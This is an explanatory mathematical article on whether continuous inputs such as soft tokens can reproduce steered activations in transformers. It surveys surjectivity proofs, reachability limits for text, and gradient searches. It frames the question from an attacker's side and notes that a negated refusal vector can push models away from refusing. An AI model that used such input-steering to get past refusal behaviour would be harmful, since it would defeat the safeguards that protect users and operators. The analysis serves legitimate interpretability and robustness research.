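# Steering a Transformer's Internal Activations Through Continuous Inputs

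## What does it mean to steer an activation from the input?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all large language models. It converts text into vectors (lists of numbers), changes these vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can edit an activation partway through the computation to change how the model behaves, which is called activation steering. Someone using a chat service can change the activations only by changing the input.

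Steering an activation from the input means finding an input that makes the model, running normally, produce an activation chosen in advance. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what counts as an input. Someone who can feed arbitrary vectors to the first layer has far more freedom than someone who can only enter text.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the computation from text to prediction. First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two language models that anyone can download, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model stores one vector, the token embedding, for each token in the vocabulary and looks up the vectors for the tokens in the text. In the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, each vector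 has 2,880 entries, so a prompt of five tokens enters the first layer as five points in a space of 2,880 dimensions.

GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a position vector to each embedding. Many newer models, including gpt-oss, instead rotate vectors inside the attention computation. These rotary positions are never added to the running vector itself, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes for GPT-J.

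That running vector is the residual stream. There is one at each token position, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) work on each position separately. The two come in pairs, and when papers number the layers of a model they usually count pairs; gpt-oss-120b has 36. Write $h_i^{(0)}$ for the input vector at position $i$ and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream there after layer $\ell$. One layer then performs two additions:

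$$u_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N(h_1^{(\ell-1)}),\dots,N(h_i^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = u_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(N(u_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

$N$ stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. The common version, LayerNorm, has this definition in Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\|x-\bar{x}\|/\sqrt{d}}+\beta$$

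Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $\bar{x}$ is their average, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors learned in training, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The fraction always has length $\sqrt{d}$, however long $x$ was. (The gpt-oss models use a variant that skips subtracting the average.) An attention or MLP layer receives only normalised vectors, so the size of what it can add is limited. The stream itself never passes through the normalisation on its way up, so a change made at one layer carries forward additively to the output, as *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) notes for GPT-2. Older models such as BERT normalise after the addition, which keeps the stream at a fixed scale, but the discussion here is about models that normalise before each layer, as most current language models do.

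Attention is a weighted average. Leaving out a scaling factor, and with $a_j$ for the normalised vector at position $j$, a single attention head computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(a)_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\exp\!\big(a_j^\top K^\top Q\,a_i\big)\,V a_j$$

The trained matrices $K$ and $Q$ determine how much weight position $j$ gets, $V$ determines what it contributes, and $Z_i$ makes the weights sum to one. The sum stops at $j=i$ because attention is causal, meaning each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Changing the fourth input vector can therefore alter the residual stream from position 4 onwards, but positions 1 to 3 stay the same at every layer. In gpt-oss-120b, alternate attention layers also have a window of 128 tokens, so vectors further back contribute nothing directly in those layers.

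After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities at the last position are the prediction for the next token. The model selects a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

### Editing an activation directly

Steering rests on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. If $v$ is such a direction, a steering vector, then adding a multiple of it during the forward pass should strengthen the concept:

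$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}+\alpha v$$

A negative strength $\alpha$ should weaken it. The usual way to obtain $v$ is the difference of means. One collects prompts that show the behaviour ($D_+$) and prompts that do not ($D_-$), records the activation of each at some layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and subtracts the averages:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{s\in D_+}h_p^{(\ell)}(s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{s\in D_-}h_p^{(\ell)}(s)$$

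Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, built a vector for "answer in German" in this way, by contrasting questions and answers in German with the same ones in English. With the vector added at four layers, the small model Gemma-2-2B answered 90 percent of 30 English prompts in German. Akar also built a refusal vector by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, then used its negative to push models away from refusing.

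Methods differ in how they compute the steering vector and where they add it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the difference between the activations on two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages this difference over hundreds of pairs of prompts to reduce noise, and adds the vector at every position after the prompt. The vector can be extracted at one position and added at another, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) distinguishes the two positions in its notation. "The steered activation" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify where the vector is added.

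Editing an activation breaks the update equations at one point, because $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is no longer what layer $\ell$ computes from the vectors below it. In a run without edits, the equations hold everywhere, so no input can reproduce the whole edited run. If an input matched the activations just below the edit at every position, layer $\ell$ would compute the ordinary, unsteered value. An input can at most match the edited run from layer $\ell$ upwards, using different activations below. That would be enough in practice, because the later layers depend only on the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the same stream at every position gives the same prediction.

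Steering and prompting also differ in timing. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as applying the steering vector again at every position, including the positions of tokens that the model has just generated. A prompt is entered only once, so it can influence later tokens only through attention to the earlier positions.

### The map from inputs to activations

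Hold the weights of the model fixed and consider prompts with $n$ positions. The forward pass then defines a function $F_p^{(\ell)}$ that takes the $n$ input vectors $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$. If $X$ is the set of inputs that someone is permitted to use, the reachable set is

$$R_p^{(\ell)}(X)=\{\,F_p^{(\ell)}(x) : x\in X\,\}$$

A target activation $t$ is reachable if some input $x$ satisfies $F_p^{(\ell)}(x)=t$, and any such $x$ is a preimage of $t$. If every activation in the $d$-dimensional space is reachable, the map is surjective.

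The term "reachable" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system into a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *What's the Magic Word?*, first for text. In their definition, an output is reachable from a given piece of text if some prompt, combined with that text, makes the model produce it. They then extended the definition to vectors and divided the input into $k$ positions that the controller sets and $m$ positions that the controller cannot change. This division matters as much as the choice of $X$. Reachability requires only that a preimage exist, even if finding it would take too much computation to be practical.

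### Four sets of permitted inputs

The least restrictive choice of $X$ allows any vector at the controlled positions. Akar calls such a vector a soft token, in contrast to a discrete token from the vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab assume this degree of control but note that typical deployments do not provide it. Unconstrained reachability describes which activations can be reached with these vectors.

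A tighter set admits only vectors within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a real token embedding. This is the right set when an attacker can perturb the embeddings only slightly, or when the system rejects vectors too far from every embedding in its vocabulary. At $\varepsilon=0$ the set contains only the token embeddings, and it includes any given vector once $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

Many models also accept images or sound. There an encoder, a separate network, converts the picture or the recording into vectors that take their place among the token embeddings. The user picks pixels, and can obtain only those vectors that the encoder yields for some valid image. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so for a continuous encoder the vectors stay within a bounded region too. (The gpt-oss models are text-only, so for them this set is empty.)

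The last case is ordinary text, where each controlled position must hold one of the stored embeddings. The number of such inputs is finite, though five positions and 201,088 tokens already allow about $3\times10^{26}$ prompts. Mishra and colleagues observe that even with no limit on length, the prompts are countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), whereas the points of activation space are not. Most points of that space must therefore lie in what they call holes, which no prompt can reach. Realistic reachability means reaching an activation with text, images or audio that a deployed system accepts.

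Text embeddings lie inside the near-embedding set, which lies inside the set of free vectors, and the sets of activations they can reach nest in the same order. The encoder's outputs are also free vectors, so if no free vector reaches a target activation, no text or image can reach it either. But free vectors may reach activations that text cannot. A proof that free vectors can reach every activation therefore does not establish how much a text prompt can reach, and showing that no text reaches a certain activation does not protect a system that lets users supply vectors.

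### What an "arbitrary target" leaves open

If each word is one token, the prompt "The capital of France is" has five input embeddings. An attacker can replace the one at position 4, for "France", with any vector, but the other four stay fixed. Can the attacker produce an arbitrary activation?

The activation at position 2 cannot be steered, because causal attention keeps later inputs from affecting "capital". Its reachable set at each layer is therefore a single point.

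Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if the layers are continuous functions, then for any single layer and any target activation at position 4, there is an input vector at that position that produces the target. The layers of gpt-oss-120b are not strictly continuous, because a router sends each token to four of 128 small MLPs and the selection changes abruptly. The chosen vector is in the residual stream at position 4 from the start, and its norm can be as large as the attacker likes.

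The model predicts the next word from position 5, where the stream starts from the fixed embedding of "is". The attacker's vector can influence this stream only through attention, which takes normalised vectors as input. After $\ell$ layers, the activation is the embedding of "is" plus $2\ell$ additions, each of limited size, so no target beyond a certain radius is reachable, however extreme the vector at position 4. The interesting targets may all lie well within that radius, but the theorem that settles reachability at position 4 does not settle whether they can be reached at position 5.

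The number of layers matters because each additional target layer adds numbers to match without adding any inputs to adjust. One controlled position supplies 2,880 adjustable numbers. A target at position 4 has 2,880 numbers for a single layer, but 5,760 for layers 10 and 20 together. A smooth map cannot fill a space of twice its own dimension, so almost all such pairs of activations are unreachable, although each half might be reachable separately. The same limit applies to targeting positions 4 and 5 at one layer. Akar's experiments match activations at four layers and several positions at once, using a suffix of 20 soft tokens. With more than five target positions, the target has more numbers than the suffix supplies. Some targets could still have a preimage, but no general theorem can guarantee one.

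If the attacker can only swap "France" for another token, there are 201,088 candidates, and so at most 201,088 activations at any given layer and position. An arbitrary target will almost certainly not match any of them exactly. Whether one comes within a distance $\delta$ of the target depends on $\delta$ and on how one measures distance. Mishra and colleagues prove their results for exact matches and leave closeness to future work. Akar minimises the squared distance, then checks whether the model behaves as it would with the steering vector. For anyone concerned with misuse, the check on behaviour is more informative than the distance, because slightly different activations can lead to the same answer.

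An attacker who controlled all five input positions, with free vectors and continuous layers, could set the activations of all five positions at any one layer to whatever they liked. Users of chat systems rarely have this much control, because the system wraps their text in a template. The template's closing tokens come after everything the user wrote and just before the reply, and Akar's targets lie at these positions. The user is therefore like the attacker who controls "France" and wants to set the activation at "is".

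## Is there a continuous input for every target activation?

In a standard transformer, every target activation at a single layer has a continuous input that produces it, provided the layers are continuous functions and the attacker can set the input vector at every position. Jiang and Haghtalab derive this from the fact that each layer adds a vector of limited length to the residual stream, so an attacker who can choose any input vectors can compensate for what the layers add. At positions where the input is fixed, the same limit restricts how far the attacker can move the activations.

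All of this concerns free vectors. For text, Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely has no prompt that produces it.

### One block

Take a single attention or MLP layer, together with the normalisation before it and the addition after it, and call the whole thing a block. Ignoring other positions for the moment, a block computes

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where $f$ is the attention or MLP layer. Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem 3.1 states that $g$ is surjective for every continuous $f$ from $d$-dimensional space to itself. How the developer trained $f$ makes no difference, so safety training cannot remove any activation from the set that free vectors can reach.

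The proof begins with the normalisation. Before LayerNorm applies its learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, its output has length at most $\sqrt d$, so

$$\|\mathrm{LN}(x)\|\le\sqrt d\,\|\gamma\|+\|\beta\|$$

This bound is loose (if every entry of $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is zero, it equals $d$, although the true maximum is $\sqrt d$), but any finite bound is enough. The input to $f$ lies in a ball of fixed radius, however large $x$ is. Since $f$ is continuous, it is bounded on that ball, so there is a number $M$ with $\|f(\mathrm{LN}(x))\|\le M$ for every $x$.

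Now choose a target $t$. A preimage is an $x$ with $x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))=t$. Moving one term across gives

$$x=t-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Let $F(x)$ be the right-hand side. Then $x$ is a preimage of $t$ exactly when it is a fixed point of $F$, meaning $F(x)=x$. Since $f$ contributes at most $M$, $\|F(x)\|\le\|t\|+M$ for every $x$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $R=\|t\|+M+1$ into itself.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from the interval $[-R,R]$ to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Applied to $F$, it gives a point $x^*$ with $F(x^*)=x^*$, and therefore $g(x^*)=t$.

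The same equation shows roughly where to look. Every preimage differs from the target by $f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, which has length at most $M$, so

$$\|t\|-M\;\le\;\|x^*\|\;\le\;\|t\|+M$$

An attacker therefore never needs a vector much longer than the target, relative to $M$. The vector may still not resemble a token embedding, because $M$ can be far larger than the distances between embeddings.

The argument assumes only that the normalisation is continuous and that its output has a maximum length. Both are also true of RMSNorm, the variant without mean subtraction.

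### From one block to the whole network

For a sequence of $n$ positions, Jiang and Haghtalab join the $n$ vectors into one vector with $nd$ entries and repeat the proof in that larger space (Theorem 3.2). Each position is normalised separately, so the combined input to $f$ still comes from a bounded region, and the proof holds however attention mixes the positions. For a stack of blocks, one finds the stream that must enter the last block to produce the target, then the stream that must enter the block before it, and so on back to the input.

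One can also treat the stack as a whole. The output of attention is a weighted average of the vectors $V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$, and an average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. If $B_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is the maximum length of a normalised vector, attention adds at most $\|V\|B_{\mathrm{LN}}$, no matter how many positions there are. The MLP layer adds at most some constant $B_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ for the reason given above. Summing over the first $\ell$ layers gives

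$$\|h_i^{(\ell)}-x_i\|\;\le\;C_\ell,\qquad C_\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\|V_k\|\,B_{\mathrm{LN},k}+B_{\mathrm{MLP},k}\Big)$$

at every position $i$. Jiang and Haghtalab prove this inequality for a finite stack of transformer layers, and most of the limits below follow from it. It says that the first $\ell$ layers together have the form "input plus a bounded function", so a single application of Brouwer's theorem covers all of them. It also places every preimage within $C_\ell$ of the target, position by position. Jiang and Haghtalab give no value of $C_\ell$ for a trained model.

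By the same argument, an attacker who controls only "France" can reach any target at that position. Causal attention keeps the earlier streams fixed, so the stream at that position is again the attacker's vector plus a bounded continuous function of it. An attacker who controls several positions can solve for them one at a time, from left to right. Jiang and Haghtalab did this with gradient descent to find inputs for GPT-2.

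The residual connection and the normalisation are both essential here. Attention alone can fail, as a case with one-entry vectors shows. Let $V=1$ and $K^\top Q=-1$, and let the first input be 0 and the second $a$. The second output is

$$\frac{a\,e^{-a^2}}{1+e^{-a^2}}=\frac{a}{e^{a^2}+1}$$

As $a$ grows, its weight in the average shrinks faster than $a$ increases, and the output never exceeds 0.28 in size. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a similar limit for a set of parameters with positive volume. Once the first output is within some bound, no input can produce a large second output.

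MLPs alone can fail to be surjective for a simpler reason. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if all the weights leading to the first output entry are positive, that entry cannot fall below its bias. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, goes only slightly below zero, so the same argument works with a different constant. The set of such weights also has positive volume. But a row of several thousand weights in a trained network is very unlikely to be all positive, so the result doesn't settle whether trained MLPs are surjective.

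Positive volume matters because of how Jiang and Haghtalab define "almost always surjective". An architecture has this property if, for all parameter settings outside a set of zero volume, every target outside a set of zero volume has a preimage. A line in a plane, for example, has zero volume. Jiang and Haghtalab use this definition to exclude exceptional cases such as attention with $V=0$, which can output only zero, arguing that training is random enough never to reach them exactly.

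Their Corollary 4.1 describes transformers as almost always surjective, but the proof shows that they are surjective for all weights, including $V=0$, where an attention block returns its input. This is useful because a computer can store only finitely many weight settings. Together these have zero volume, so a result that holds for almost all weights could still fail for every setting a computer can store.

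The qualification is needed for Retention, a form of attention that has no exponential and whose weights don't sum to one. In Retention, the position's own contribution grows with the cube of its input. For almost all parameters, this growth lets the outputs reach every target outside a set of zero volume, without a residual connection. But if $V$ is not invertible, the outputs stay within a lower-dimensional subspace.

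### A two-dimensional example

Let $d=2$ and let $f$ be a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$. Write $J$ for this turn and use RMSNorm without a learned scale:

$$g(x)=x+J\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/2+\varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, typically around 0.00001, prevents division by zero. Suppose first that it is absent. The normalised vector then has length $\sqrt2$ for every $x$ other than zero, and after the quarter turn it stands at a right angle to $x$. By Pythagoras,

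$$\|g(x)\|^2=\|x\|^2+2$$

For a target of length 3, the preimage must have length $\sqrt{9-2}=\sqrt7$, about 2.65. If the target is $(3,0)$, the preimage is about $(2.33,-1.25)$. Normalising and turning the preimage gives about $(0.67,1.25)$, and adding this to the preimage gives $(3,0)$. Here $M=\sqrt2$, so by the general bound the preimage's length is between 1.59 and 4.41.

A target of length 1 would need $\|x\|^2=-1$, so no input produces it. The same is true of every target of length below $\sqrt2$. The outputs miss this whole disc because the normalised vector points in opposite directions just to the left and right of the origin. No value at the origin makes the function continuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply.

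With $\varepsilon$ included, the normalised vector shrinks smoothly to zero as $x$ does. The lengths now satisfy

$$\|g(x)\|^2=\|x\|^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\|x\|^2/2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The right-hand side rises continuously from zero, so the disc fills in.

| Length of target | Length of preimage, no $\varepsilon$ | Length of preimage, $\varepsilon=0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
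| 1 | none | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.0017 |

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem holds for the normalisation that real models compute, but the example shows that it fails for their simplified formula, which leaves out $\varepsilon$. They incorrectly say in a footnote that this omission does not change the proofs. LayerNorm without $\varepsilon$ has the same problem at every vector whose entries are all equal. The set of unreachable targets can also be large. With RMSNorm on 2,880 entries, no $\varepsilon$, and an $f$ that returns its input unchanged, no input reaches a target shorter than $\sqrt{2880}$, about 54.

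All targets of length up to $\sqrt2$ have preimages inside a disc of radius 0.08, so $g$ must stretch that disc a great deal. Near the preimage of a target of length 0.5, moving the input by 0.0001 moves the output by about 0.03, a magnification of between 260 and 300. Near the preimage of a target of length 3, the magnification is about 1. If a computer rounded inputs to multiples of 0.001, neighbouring inputs near the origin would give outputs roughly 0.3 apart, and most of the small targets would lie between those outputs.

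RMSNorm in this form can magnify small differences by up to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 316 here. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) uses the same form and relies on $\varepsilon$ to guarantee that this maximum exists. Without $\varepsilon$, the magnification has no limit. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes the same problem for LayerNorm, whose derivative grows towards infinity as the spread of the entries approaches zero. Magnifications can multiply across blocks, so in the worst case two blocks could make an input error about 100,000 times larger.

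Ordinary text seems to stay away from this region. *ModHiFi* (2025) estimates the minimum length of the vectors entering each LayerNorm on 100 samples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, and uses the result to justify treating the normalisation as well behaved in practice. An attacker aiming at an unusual activation can't rely on this result, because under the theorem the only preimage may be one that the attacker can barely represent.

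Searching for the preimage can also fail even though it exists. Because the preimage satisfies $x=F(x)$, a natural way to search for it is to pick a starting point and apply $F$ repeatedly. With $(3,0)$ as both the target and the starting point, three steps give a vector of length 2.65. For the target $(0.5,0)$, the same procedure never comes closer to the origin than about 0.91, while the preimage lies 0.0017 from it. Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but gives no efficient way to find it, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that finding a preimage may be intractable in the worst case.

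The theorem also does not guarantee a unique preimage. If $f$ reverses the normalised vector instead of turning it, so that $g(x)=x-\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, the preimages of zero include the origin and every point on a circle of radius about 1.41. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) also notes that transformer components, as functions of continuous vectors, can map different inputs to the same output. An attacker may therefore have many inputs that produce the target activation.

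### Newer architectures

Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b, whose router picks a few small MLPs (the experts) for each token, break the continuity assumption. Suppose two experts are competing for the last place and their scores are almost equal. A minute change in the input can swap them, and the layer's output jumps from one expert's contribution to the other's. *ReMoE* (2024) writes the rule as

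$$\mathrm{TopK}(x,k)_e=x_e\cdot\mathbf 1\{x_e\ge x_{[k]}\}$$

where $x_e$ is the score of expert $e$, $x_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest score, and the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The jumps occur only where scores tie, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that these ties take up zero volume. Even so, they could put many targets out of reach. In the two-dimensional example, a discontinuity at a single point made a whole disc of targets unreachable. A mixture-of-experts model could have similar holes in the set of activations it can reach, and Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem cannot rule them out.

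It can, however, limit their size. If the jumps change the activation at the target layer by at most $\delta$, we can replace the jumping function with a continuous one that stays within about $\delta$ of it and apply the theorem to the replacement. In the real model, the resulting preimage produces an activation within about $\delta$ of the target. Whether that is close enough depends on how different the competing experts are and how much an early swap changes the routing in later layers.

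*ReMoE* proposes a router that avoids the problem by using ReLU instead of the top-$k$ rule, so an expert's weight falls to zero before the expert drops out. The layer is then continuous, and the original theorem applies again.

Some recent designs replace the single residual stream with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams at each position, usually no more than four, and mix them as the computation proceeds. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models use a simplified version without the mixing. An attacker still controls only one input vector per position, and a smooth function of $d$ numbers cannot fill a space of $nd$ dimensions, so most combined states of $n$ streams are out of reach. But if each stream starts as a copy of the input and the model does not mix them, each remains the input plus bounded additions, and the proof still works for a target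 in a single stream.

*Loopback Transformer* (2026) also considers attention residuals, which replace the plain sum in ordinary residuals with a weighted average of the original input and the outputs of earlier layers. The weights come from a softmax over bounded scores, so the weight on the original input is at least some positive number $c$. The attacker can compensate for a small weight with a longer vector. If the layer outputs have length at most $M$, the fixed-point argument holds in a ball of radius $(\|t\|+M)/c$.

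### Choosing one token, then two

Control over the last position lets the attacker choose the final activation there, and usually the next token too. Every token already has some positive probability, which can be tiny, but Jiang and Haghtalab point out that surjectivity usually lets the attacker make a chosen token the most likely one. If the score of token $i$ is the inner product of the final activation with an output vector $w_i$, and $w_i$ has a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's vector, then the activation $\lambda w_i$ makes token $i$ the most likely, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows.

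The final normalisation in real models weakens this somewhat. Beyond a certain point, increasing $\lambda$ barely changes the normalised activation, so the probability of the attacker's token levels off below 1. If some normalised vector makes that token the most likely, a model that always selects the most likely token can still be made to select it.

The second token is harder to control, because a language model uses what it has just produced as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab study an idealised version in Theorem B.3. The attacker supplies $n$ free vectors, the model computes a final activation $b_1$ at the last position, and $b_1$ itself becomes the input vector at position $n+1$. The model then computes $b_2$ at that new position. By the inequality above, with $C$ for the constant of the full stack,

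$$\|b_2-b_1\|\le C$$

The attacker can choose $b_1$ freely, but $b_2$ must lie within distance $C$ of $b_1$. If $b_1$ is zero, for example, the norm of $b_2$ cannot exceed $C$. The map from the $n$ input vectors to the pair $(b_1,b_2)$ is therefore not surjective, whatever the weights or prompt length.

A deployed model feeds back the embedding of the selected token instead of $b_1$. By the same reasoning, the second activation must then lie within $C$ of the embedding of some token in the vocabulary.

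Jiang and Haghtalab prove a contrasting theorem about robot control. Their transformer policy alternates between observations and actions, producing each action at the position of the latest observation. Almost every sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observation vectors, even though earlier actions are fed back as inputs here too. The attacker freely chooses a new vector before each action, whereas in Theorem B.3 the attacker supplies nothing after the first output.

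The theorem excludes pairs of activations, which is weaker than excluding pairs of words. The model normalises the stream before scoring tokens, so an activation with a small norm can favour the same token as one with a large norm. A ball of radius $C$ around the first activation may well contain activations that favour each possible second token. Jiang and Haghtalab call the failure of surjectivity arguably reassuring, but on its own it does not rule out any particular sentence as an output.

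Stronger limits on text come from counting. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume that a transformer cannot distinguish inputs closer together than some precision $\eta$. If the embeddings lie within radius $r$, a prompt of $m$ free vectors can produce at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\eta}\right)^{dm}$$

different texts when the model always selects the most likely token. The number of possible texts with $n$ tokens is $|\mathcal V|^n$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For $m$ fixed and $n$ large enough, most texts have no such prompt.

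This does not conflict with Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity result. They work with real numbers, of which there are infinitely many, and allow one free vector for every target activation. They conclude that a transformer can output any sentence, but each word comes from a position whose input the attacker has chosen, so the model is not continuing a text by itself.

### Positions and layers outside the attacker's control

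At a position whose token the attacker cannot change, such as "is" in "The capital of France is", activations stay within a fixed radius of the token's embedding $e_p$. The bound on the layers' additions supplies that radius:

$$\|h_p^{(\ell)}-e_p\|\le C_\ell$$

whatever the attacker does elsewhere. If the attacker may shift the embedding by a distance of at most $\rho$, the right-hand side becomes $C_\ell+\rho$. A small perturbation extends the permitted region only slightly, although it may move the activation a long way inside it.

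The bound does not imply that the attacker can reach everything inside the ball. Bhargava and colleagues prove a finer limit for a single attention layer, without the residual connection or the MLP. They divide the output at a fixed position into a part from the fixed vectors and a part from the $k$ vectors that the attacker controls. If the target points in one direction and the fixed vectors pull the output sideways, the attacker's part must cancel the sideways pull. Let $Y_{\perp}$ be the sideways component of the output with no attacker vectors present. The target is unreachable if

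$$\|Y_{\perp}\|>k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,\sigma_v M_u,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_q\sigma_k M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the greatest lengths of the attacker's vectors and the fixed vectors, $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_v$ measure how much the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector, $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, and $g$ is the total unnormalised attention weight on the fixed vectors.

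The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so a longer prompt can overcome a stronger pull. It also grows exponentially with $M_u$, so the condition would not rule out any target if the attacker's vectors could have arbitrarily large norms. In a transformer that normalises before attention, $M_u$ cannot exceed $B_{\mathrm{LN}}$, which keeps the right-hand side finite. Because of the exponential growth, it may still be too large for the condition to rule out any target of interest.

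Positions before the attacker's first vector keep exactly the activations they had, because attention is causal.

Even an attacker who controls every position cannot independently choose the streams at two different layers, because the streams at all positions of layer $\ell$, together with the weights, determine every later layer. For example, the attacker can choose the streams at layer 10 or layer 20, but choosing those at layer 10 fixes those at layer 20. The additions between the two layers also have limited length, so a pair of targets that are too far apart is impossible at any position.

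Steering at several layers produces incompatible targets of this kind. Suppose someone adds $\alpha v$ at layers 10 and 12 and records the activations after each edit. An attacker then finds an input whose unedited run matches the recorded streams at layer 10, at every position. Both runs perform the same computation from there until the second edit, so at layer 12 the attacker's run differs from the recorded activation by $\alpha v$ wherever the edit was applied. The attacker can instead look for an input that matches only the streams at layer 12, after the last edit. If the layers are continuous and the input vectors can be chosen freely at every position, Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem guarantees that such an input exists.

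## Can an optimiser find such an input?

In the few experiments so far, gradient-based search has found soft tokens that change a model's behaviour in the intended way, but nobody has reported how close the resulting activations came to their targets. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar used such a search to make two small models answer English prompts in German. Mishra and colleagues also tried soft tokens but could not reproduce the text that a steered model writes. The two experiments differ in many ways, so their results may not conflict.

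### Gradient descent on soft tokens

The search begins with a target activation $t_p^{(\ell)}$ for each chosen layer $\ell$ and position $p$. The surrounding text stays fixed, and $x$ stands for the soft tokens. The loss is the squared distance to the targets, summed over the chosen layers $\Lambda$ and positions $P$:

$$L(x)=\sum_{\ell\in\Lambda}\sum_{p\in P}\big\|F_p^{(\ell)}(x)-t_p^{(\ell)}\big\|^2$$

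It is zero exactly when $x$ produces every target. Let $r(x)$ be the list of all the differences inside the norms, and $D(x)$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the entries of $x$. Gradient descent repeats the update

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\nabla L(x),\qquad \nabla L(x)=2\,D(x)^\top r(x)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network is trained, supplies $\nabla L$ in a single backward pass. Training changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone, whereas this search does the reverse. It needs the model's weights, at least while it runs.

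The search stops where the gradient is zero, which happens when $D^\top r=0$. With one soft token and a target at the same position in a single layer, $D$ is square. Wherever $D$ is invertible, the gradient is zero only if $r=0$, so the search cannot stop there unless it has reached the target. If the target contains more numbers than the soft tokens do, some nonzero $r$ always satisfies $D^\top r=0$, and the search will normally stop short of the target.

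The search can be hard even when $D$ is invertible, as it is everywhere in the two-dimensional example from the previous section (with $\varepsilon$ included). With a step size of $\eta=0.25$, gradient descent starting at $(3,0)$ converges to the preimage of the target $(3,0)$. For the target $(0.5,0)$, the step size would have to be below about 0.00001, because the function magnifies small changes almost 300-fold near that preimage and any larger step overshoots. Adam, a refinement of gradient descent, adjusts the step for each entry according to its recent gradients, which helps when the scales differ between entries.

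Machedon, a software engineer posting on the forum LessWrong, ran this kind of search on a toy network with random weights. The network had 16 inputs, a layer of 32 units and a second layer of 16 units. The target was the second layer's activations for another random input, so a matching input certainly existed. A small penalty on the input's length stood in for the requirement that a prompt be fluent. Machedon reports that 500 steps of Adam were enough to reach the target in the default run, which used one random seed. Machedon warns that discrete tokens are much harder to optimise, that attention may disrupt the effect in a transformer, and that in a large model perhaps no fluent text produces the target. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy help from a language model. The experiment shows the method working on a toy network but provides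 very little evidence about language models.

### Choosing the words that GPT-2 predicts

Jiang and Haghtalab controlled the input vectors of a real language model, GPT-2. They report an input for which the last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. GPT-2 is several years older than the article, so the sentence cannot have been in its training data.

Decoding here means reading off the highest-scoring token at each position. The left-to-right search described earlier suits this task, and there is some room for error at every position. If $w_i$ is the output vector of the desired token and $h$ the final activation, that token comes out on top whenever

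$$(w_i-w_j)^\top N(h)>0\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

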